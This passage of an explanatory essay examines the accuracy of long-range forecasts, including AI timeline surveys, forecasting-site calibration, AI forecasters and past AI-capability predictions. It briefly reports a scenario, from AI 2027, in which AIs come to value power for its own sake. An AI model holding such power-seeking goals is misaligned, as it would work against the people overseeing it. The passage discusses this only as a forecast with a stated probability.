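*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored two small sets of the project's 25-year forecasts, which came due by 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Both groups gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, spending about a minute on each country.

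The table shows their average Brier scores. The "same for all" columns show the score from giving every case the same probability, equal to how often such changes happened. No forecaster could have known that figure in advance.

| Horizon | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: same for all | Borders: experts | Borders: non-experts | Borders: same for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
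| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew about 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons, and expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. However, part of the growth came from events becoming more likely over longer periods, not from a loss of skill. Only 2% of the events in the nuclear questions had happened after five years, compared with 12% after 25, and it is easy to get a good Brier score on rare events. Someone who answered 0% every time would have scored 0.02 at five years and 0.12 at 25.

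*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, therefore used a measure that doesn't depend on how common the event is, called the area under the curve (AUC). If you pick at random one case in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, the AUC is the chance that the forecaster gave the first a higher probability. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

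The curve in the name plots the percentage of real cases caught against the percentage of other cases that raise a false alarm, for every possible threshold for action. For example, a government that acted whenever an expert's five-year probability of a new nuclear power reached 30% would have caught 82% of the real cases and raised a false alarm in 4% of the others.

On this measure, the nuclear experts' scores for forecasting which countries would have nuclear weapons barely fell, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25. The non-experts' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On border changes, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, so the non-experts' nuclear forecasts were more accurate at 25 years than either group's border forecasts were at five.

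Tetlock and colleagues adopt an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks long-range forecasting works where causes are regular. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs certain technology, money, and leaders who want one badly enough to put up with sanctions. Specialists can track these conditions for years. The causes of border changes are less regular, since a border can move because of a civil war, an invasion, a negotiation or the collapse of a government, and each case has its own history.

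The experts' 25-year forecasts fit this account. On average, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea more than a 70% chance each, while non-experts gave them a little over 50%. Non-experts also gave Japan and South Korea, which could build a bomb but have strong reasons not to, about twice the chance that experts did. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away", and it carried out its first test nine years later.

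This evidence is encouraging but very thin. The nuclear result depends on three countries, two of which count twice because they were on both lists. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The forecasts were also scored against a single course of events, which favored the experts. In 1997 the experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, against 13% for non-experts. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had.

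Many of the forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods, a mistake that matters more as the horizon grows. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 36% chance within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. Most people who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more raised it by less than a constant risk would imply. Averaging several people's forecasts reduced the errors, most of all at 25 years.

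Accuracy fell much faster among ordinary forecasters in Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, than among the nuclear experts, who lost almost none in 25 years on a different set of questions. Most of the tournament's questions were about events one to six months away. According to Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance on the AUC when they answered roughly 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusual accuracy in such tournaments, were clearly better than chance at that distance, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days.

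These results don't easily justify confidence in forecasts of AI dates. The AUC measures how well forecasters pick the right countries from a list, so a forecaster who halved every probability would keep the same score. A forecast of when AI will automate software engineering concerns a single event, so there is nothing to sort, and the only possible error is in the probabilities.

### Why old forecasts are little help

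Larger collections of long-range forecasts exist, and Open Philanthropy hoped to learn from them how much to trust its own. It learned little, and gave seven reasons why. These included vague wording, missing data, missing probabilities, and the usual lack of a simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending a trend or polling educated people. Tetlock could at least calculate how well random guessing, his "dart-throwing chimp", would do, because his questions had fixed answers to choose from.

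The forecasters also had little reason to be accurate. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever checked the results. When one method seemed to beat another, few studies could show why, since almost none had assigned methods at random. Finally, old forecasts may not resemble the ones people make today. Open Philanthropy's staff knew about Tetlock's findings and many had practiced calibration, but they wrote their questions in a hurry and often had no past frequency to start from.

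Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study of more than 400 old forecasts and was disappointed again, this time by how the study handled dates. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, so it marked down some forecasts that were right or nearly right about the year they named. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that American deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the employment rate of working-age Canadian women in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual rate was 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast as a failure because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985.

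### When distant questions look easier

Public forecasting sites have far more data, though most of it covers less than five years. On PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists where anyone can write a question and anyone can rule on the answer, longer-range forecasts have had *better* scores:

| Time from forecast to answer | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Score expected if those probabilities were perfectly calibrated |
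|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The last column helps to explain why. If two forecasters are equally well calibrated, the one who says 95% will get a better Brier score than the one who says 60%, because the question allows more confidence. The gap between the two columns of scores is almost the same in every row, at 0.022 to 0.024. So as people looked further ahead, they gave more extreme probabilities, probably because they were answering easier questions, but they did not become better calibrated.

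People ask different questions about the far future than about next month. Few ask who will win a close election in 2040, because there is nothing to go on, but they do ask about population, climate or whether a country will still exist. Suppose forecasters score 0.20 on a close election a month ahead and 0.10 the day before, where lower scores are better. Suppose also that they score 0.04 ten years ahead and 0.01 one year ahead on whether the world's population will pass a certain figure. Accuracy improves on both questions as the answer approaches, but the ten-year population forecasts are still more accurate than either set of election forecasts.

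Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this effect. Relative to the average score for their question, earlier forecasts do worse on both PredictionBook and Metaculus. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

On Metaculus, the apparent improvement in accuracy at longer ranges came partly from a statistical mistake. An early analysis grouped forecasts by range, calculated one Brier score for each group, and found a correlation of around −0.2 between range and error. A reader who repeated the calculation without the groups got about +0.02, meaning that accuracy fell very slightly with range, and the analyst agreed that the grouping had been wrong. PredictionBook's correlation stayed slightly negative in the reader's version, at about −0.02. The corrected analysis also compared whole questions. On PredictionBook, questions that stayed open a year longer had Brier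 scores about 0.007 lower (better). On Metaculus, any such difference could easily have been due to chance.

We can't tell from the same data when forecasts become worthless. One way to estimate that date is to fit a curve that rises toward 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and see when it gets there. With one reasonable curve, Metaculus forecasts become nearly useless after 3.6 years and PredictionBook forecasts after 18. With another, which fits the data about equally well, this happens after 75 days and less than one day, respectively. Tetlock and colleagues extended their own results similarly. On their curve, border forecasts are no better than a coin flip after a little more than 50 years, while nuclear experts still do well better than that after 100. Those estimates are just as doubtful, since they are based on three horizons, the longest of which is 25 years.

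Forecasters on these sites also overestimate the chance of "yes", and by more at longer range. On PredictionBook, a rough correction fitted to the more active users would turn a forecast of 50% into 45% if the answer is less than a year away, and into 32% if it is more than five years away. Metaculus forecasts were well calibrated within a year but too high beyond that. This is probably because most questions ask whether some particular new thing will happen, and people forget how rarely such things happen because almost anything sounds possible given enough time.

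Part of this pattern may come from the way these analyses measure range, which is the time from the forecast to the answer. For example, 100 questions might each have a ten-year deadline and a 20% chance of resolving "yes", with two doing so each year. A forecaster who says 20% for all of them is perfectly calibrated. But the ten that resolve "yes" in the first five years count as short-range. The other 90 count as long-range, and only ten of them, or 11%, resolve "yes", so the forecaster seems to overestimate the chance of "yes" at long range. The forecaster also seems unusually accurate there, with a Brier score of 0.11 on those 90 questions compared with 0.16 on all 100. Grouping the forecasts by their original deadline would avoid the problem.

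For AI, the safest assumption is that the long-range probability of a "yes" on a hobbyist site is probably somewhat too high, though nobody has measured well by how much. That bias is an average across all kinds of subjects, and forecasters could easily set probabilities too low on a fast-moving one.

### Metaculus on its own AI questions

Metaculus has examined its record on AI questions, using 64 yes-or-no questions with known answers and 88 that asked for a number or a date. It scored the second group with the CRPS but rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1, so these scores are not in years.

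| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Median of recent users' forecasts | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Version that gives more weight to users with good records | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No information (50%, or an even spread) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

A critic described Metaculus's performance on yes-or-no AI questions as "near chance", based on a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of them. Metaculus replied that a score of 0.207 can be respectable on hard questions. If the true chance of each event is between 30% and 70%, even a forecaster who knows those chances exactly should expect an average score worse than 0.207. In a simulation that assumed the users' probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

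That shows the forecasters could have been well calibrated, but not that they knew very much. Always saying 50% is also easy to beat. If a third of the questions resolved "yes", someone who said 33% every time would have scored 0.22, not much worse than the users' median. The weighted version would still have scored clearly better. The results on numbers and dates are better evidence of skill, since the users' errors were little more than half those of an even spread.

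Even so, the analysis provides little evidence about long-range AI forecasts. It didn't separate the questions by horizon, and it included topics such as new laws, company strategies and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warns that a good record across these topics doesn't guarantee an accurate date for AGI.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and at short range they are about as good as the best people. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and temperatures, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, against 0.081 for superforecasters. It extended the trend to predict that AI would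 match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, built by the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

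In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems. The superforecasters had answered once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the comparison has to adjust statistically for how difficult the questions were. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned to question superforecasters again in the fall of 2026.

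Another objection is that some AI systems may be repeating market prices. ForecastBench shows its entrants a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's answers followed those prices almost exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices and found that 442 were significantly worse than copying the price. After correcting for the number of tests, none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so the benchmark is a weaker test of independent judgment, but this doesn't favor either the AI systems or the humans.

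A live contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system last summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks the best language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

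All of this evidence is about short horizons. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April 2026 that only a fraction had resolved, and that these were disproportionately questions with the shortest horizons and questions based on data series. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the longest horizon for comparing them with AI is still under two and a half years, and their ten-year forecasts won't resolve until 2034.

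AI systems may already have information about what happened in past decades, which makes it hard for researchers to save time by testing them on old questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust claims of parity based on such questions. A fair 25-year test would need a capable model with no information about the last 25 years.

People have begun to ask AI forecasters about the distant future anyway. For his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two of them whether the rate of common colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. One said 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody will know until 2040. Alexander also asked about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, which he hopes for. The systems gave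 it 1% and 2.2%. He didn't accept these numbers, because he thought the question was too different from the ones AI forecasters had proved themselves on. He may be right, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time he disliked them.

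## Why do the same experts give dates decades apart?

Experts can give very different dates for what looks like the same event when the question is worded differently. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 researchers replied, about 15% of those it reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* by 2116.

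The tasks question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The occupations question was about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included instructions to ignore cases in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The dates are therefore for when such machines could be built, even if nobody used them.

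| Group forecast | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

If anything, the occupations date should be earlier. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do the surgeon's job. AI Impacts put the tasks question to 1,714 people and the occupations question to 774 others, so no individual contradicted themselves. But it assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, which was more than sixty years in each of the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

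Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One, which can't explain much of the gap, is that people answering the occupations question may have allowed for wars or other disasters, since only the tasks question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. According to a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the group gave full automation of occupations a 20% chance by 2051, but put the probability for tasks above 50% by then. For disruption alone to lower 50% to 20%, respondents would have had to expect a 60% chance that a disaster within 28 years would be bad enough to stop AI.

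The order of the questions is a better candidate. Before people gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Anyone who has just thought of a very hard job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all of them. (The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, which is to say close to their own.)

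Some respondents may also have missed the instruction about adoption. Even specialists with time to check can make this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the occupations date is later because it requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, but respondents were told to ignore deployment.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

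AI Impacts also varied how it asked for dates. Half of the respondents to each question gave the number of years until the event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within given numbers of years. A person with a clear idea of how likely the event was to happen by each year would give matching answers either way, but the two groups' answers were far apart. The table shows the median answers from Adamczewski's reanalysis.

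| What people were asked | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For tasks, the typical respondent gave a 50% chance within 20 years when asked for a year, and within 40 years when asked for a probability. When Grace and colleagues combined the individual answers into group forecasts, the figures were 17 and 34 years. They don't know which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they weighted both equally to get 2047. If AI Impacts had asked only for years, it would have reported about 2040, and if it had asked only for probabilities, about 2057.

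The difference may arise partly because asking for the year when an event becomes 90% likely implies that it will become that likely. Someone who thinks the probability will level off at 60% has no honest answer, and may give a date anyway or write an enormous number. A few enormous answers raised the mean for a 50% chance of automating every occupation to about 780,000 years, although the median was 70.

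### Turning thousands of answers into one date

Each respondent supplied only three points on a curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date was the year in which this average reached 50%.

Adamczewski checked both steps. The type of curve they used, a gamma distribution, has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Such errors hardly affected the group forecast, which was almost the same when Adamczewski used curves that matched every point exactly.

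The choice of average matters much more. Suppose three experts give an event a 5%, 5% and 95% chance by some year. Their mean probability is 35% and their median is 5%, and neither describes the group well. The real answers about occupations were similarly split. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people near zero and another near 100%. The mean probability of about 50% in 2116 therefore mostly reflects this split, and few people in the group thought the chances were even. The doubters also hold the mean down so much that, with the original method, it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

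Averaging years instead of probabilities causes a different problem, because a date can be only a little too early but thousands of years too late. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median year given for a 50% chance of such machines was 2040, and the mean was 2081.

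Adamczewski's preferred summary uses the median and gives the tasks and occupations questions equal weight. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He acknowledges that these choices are uncertain, and has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He merged the questions mainly because readers were choosing between them. Of 20 articles that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those, including Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's paper on AI and interest rates, gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations.

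That is a good reason to report both dates, but a weaker reason to merge them. The merged date, 2073, is not an answer to any question respondents were asked, and if they thought the questions were about two different events, it describes neither. Adamczewski's advice to show the range of opinion is more useful. By his figures, the middle half of experts put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

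AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, but those results can't yet replace the dates 2047 and 2116 here. Grace's *FAQ* still described the new results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and the 2026 review treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

### The condition behind 2050

A more recent date for AGI has a condition attached that is easy to miss. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, as well as superforecasters and the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition, which has two parts:

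- A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming it happened before 2100, and the median expert said 2050. Experts see a less than even chance of AGI by 2050, because that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees, or agrees only after 2100. The institute's heading for these results gives 2050 as the median forecast without the condition, so a hurried reader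 would think that experts see an even chance by then.

To include that 20%, we multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| By this year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 25% × 0.8 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% × 0.8 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 75% × 0.8 = 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 100% × 0.8 = 80% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%. The conditional probability must then be 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the curve is roughly straight between those years, the median is 2057 or 2058, so about 2060. This is an estimate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians, and the panelist in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. An exact answer would need each panelist's own pair of forecasts.

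The correction is larger for people who doubt that AGI is coming. Someone who gives it a 10% chance before 2100 could also say that, if it does come, the median date is 2050. That person would seem to agree with the panel, but their unconditional median date would not fall within this century.

LEAP's 2060 is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, but this doesn't show that experts now expect AI to take longer, because LEAP asked a different mix of experts a different question. LEAP's AGI should be easier to build than a machine that does every task, since it needs no body, can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and can cost more than a human worker. But LEAP's question also requires a commercial product and a majority vote.

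Because of the vote, panelists are partly forecasting opinion. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute has planned the surveys only through 2028, so it may also be unclear who would vote in 2060. The definition isn't completely settled either. A footnote to the same results describes AGI as a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

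### A share of votes is not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier LEAP result that also depended on a vote. LEAP's first surveys, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society.

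The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Readers noticed two problems. LEAP had asked which scenario would be *closest* to reality, and the closest one could still be wrong about cancer or the Pulitzer Prize. The panelists had also predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

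Suppose one panelist is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average vote of 23%, but the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance. A predicted share equals a probability only if the whole panel would vote the same way, which AI experts rarely do.

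The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report in November 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The new wording is accurate, but it gives readers much less information about the chance of rapid progress than the original appeared to.

### The most likely year and the most likely story

People can also confuse a median date with the most likely date (the mode), as some newspapers did with *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues had tried to prevent this with a note they added to the scenario in November 2025. They had already written that being concrete meant describing "one of many possible futures".

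A story that seems likely at every step can end on an unlikely date. Suppose AI has to pass three milestones in order. Each has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three, regardless of how long the others take. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will have AI pass all three in three years. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. The most likely total is five years and the median is six.

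In an online discussion titled *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a reader warned that stories written one likely step at a time tend to date events too early. One of the scenario's authors replied that by "mode" they had meant only the most likely year, which for most of them had been around 2027 or 2028. If so, the date wasn't simply a product of the storytelling, though people who write their own scenarios could easily date events too early this way.

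A scenario's events and its date need separate probabilities. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland discusses the goals that AIs develop in the scenario he co-wrote. They come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power, for their own sake. He recalls that he and his co-authors gave this only a 10% or 20% chance, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict that any specific guess is unlikely to be right. The scenario could therefore be right about AGI arriving in 2027 but wrong about its goals, which are an important part of the story.

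### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's current dates are conditional too, because all of its forecasts since August 2026 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. That month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they hadn't been clear about whether they were forecasting what would happen or what would happen if AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible. Their supporting documents implied that they had allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, but they had given this little thought, and some of them had assumed the opposite.

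To turn such a forecast into a prediction of what will happen, a reader needs two more numbers:

chance of the event = (1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *q*

where *s* is the chance of a slowdown that begins in time to matter, *p* is the chance of the event without one, and *q* is the chance of the event despite one. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows down. If a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown, which would cut the 70% to 20%, the overall probability is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%. The reader can accept everything the forecaster believes about the technology and still have a median date that is later than the forecaster's.

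The new condition makes the group's older forecasts harder to compare with its newer ones. A member who had allowed for regulation and then stopped would give an earlier date without having learned anything about AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead don't say how much of any change came from this. The new condition can't explain much of the big revision in November, because the August forecasts already assumed no slowdown.

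They think the conditional forecast is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. They are probably right for a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because it needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. A student choosing a career has no say in that decision and needs the unconditional forecast, which includes the chance that governments will act.

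## How well have dated forecasts of AI capability done?

Most forecasters since 2021 expected slower AI progress than occurred, and on one question a large group of researchers gave a date almost three decades too late. People who follow AI closely have made good forecasts one year ahead. The heads of AI companies have tended to name dates that were too early.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given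 this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%.

The table also shows the chances they gave to the scores that language models later reached on three tests. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
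|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts were badly wrong too, but every row favors them over the superforecasters, by between two and four to one. The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1. That would be overwhelming evidence if the rows were independent, but better language models were behind all of them, so this was closer to one large surprise than to four.

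The experts did better on AI, but not necessarily because they knew more. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields expected more change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

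The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The group's median was much more accurate than a typical individual and may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat the trend. The comparison covers all the tournament's subjects, including many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened, so it doesn't show how well extending the trend would have worked for AI alone. An event such as a gold medal also has no obvious trend to extend.

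An earlier contest had the same result as the XPT. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other tests. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores, which fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The superforecasters were further off. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

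### A prize problem by 2054

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median answer as about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the forecast would look too late even without that result.

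The researchers expected it to take about thirty years, and it took 21 months. Herbert Simon's chess forecast was too early by about as many years as theirs was too late, and people have ridiculed his since the 1960s.

The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because a median date allows for earlier ones. Assuming a constant hazard, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance that the problem would be solved within 21 months. That is still a bad forecast, roughly as bad as the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad.

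People who expected fast progress missed this too. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems whose answers are known and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, whose skepticism about Elon Musk's dates has held up so far, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

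### Which trend to extend

Forecasters have also underestimated progress over much shorter horizons. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. He expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the average panelist's forecast. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

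Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He had also misjudged the shape of the curve on tests like FrontierMath, where going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Suppose the odds of a model solving a typical problem double every few months. A score that starts at 2% would then rise to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone who saw only the first step and added two points each time would expect 14% at the end.

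LEAP's forecasts of METR time horizons went out of date even faster. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's forecast for December had come true before the survey closed. (Todd says this happened in April, probably because he counts from the model's release.)

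Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months requires doubling about every seven months. That was METR's long-run trend, but the recent trend was doubling about every four months, which would have reached 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought he was on track. The typical forecast matched the slower trend, whether or not the panelists calculated it that way. So the advice to "extrapolate the trend" helped only if forecasters had a view on which trend to use.

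The panel's longer-range answers are harder to explain. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, so together the two imply a doubling time of at least 29 months after 2026. Neither trend is close to that, although the two medians may come from different people. Superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028, and the public expected it in 2037.

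### One year ahead

The best results come from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, which asked for forecasts of the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, seventeen years before the date in the 2023 researcher survey.

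They forecast the best scores on five tests. The starting scores below include results from o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The last column is the actual gain divided by the median forecast gain, so a figure above 100% means the median forecast was too low.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
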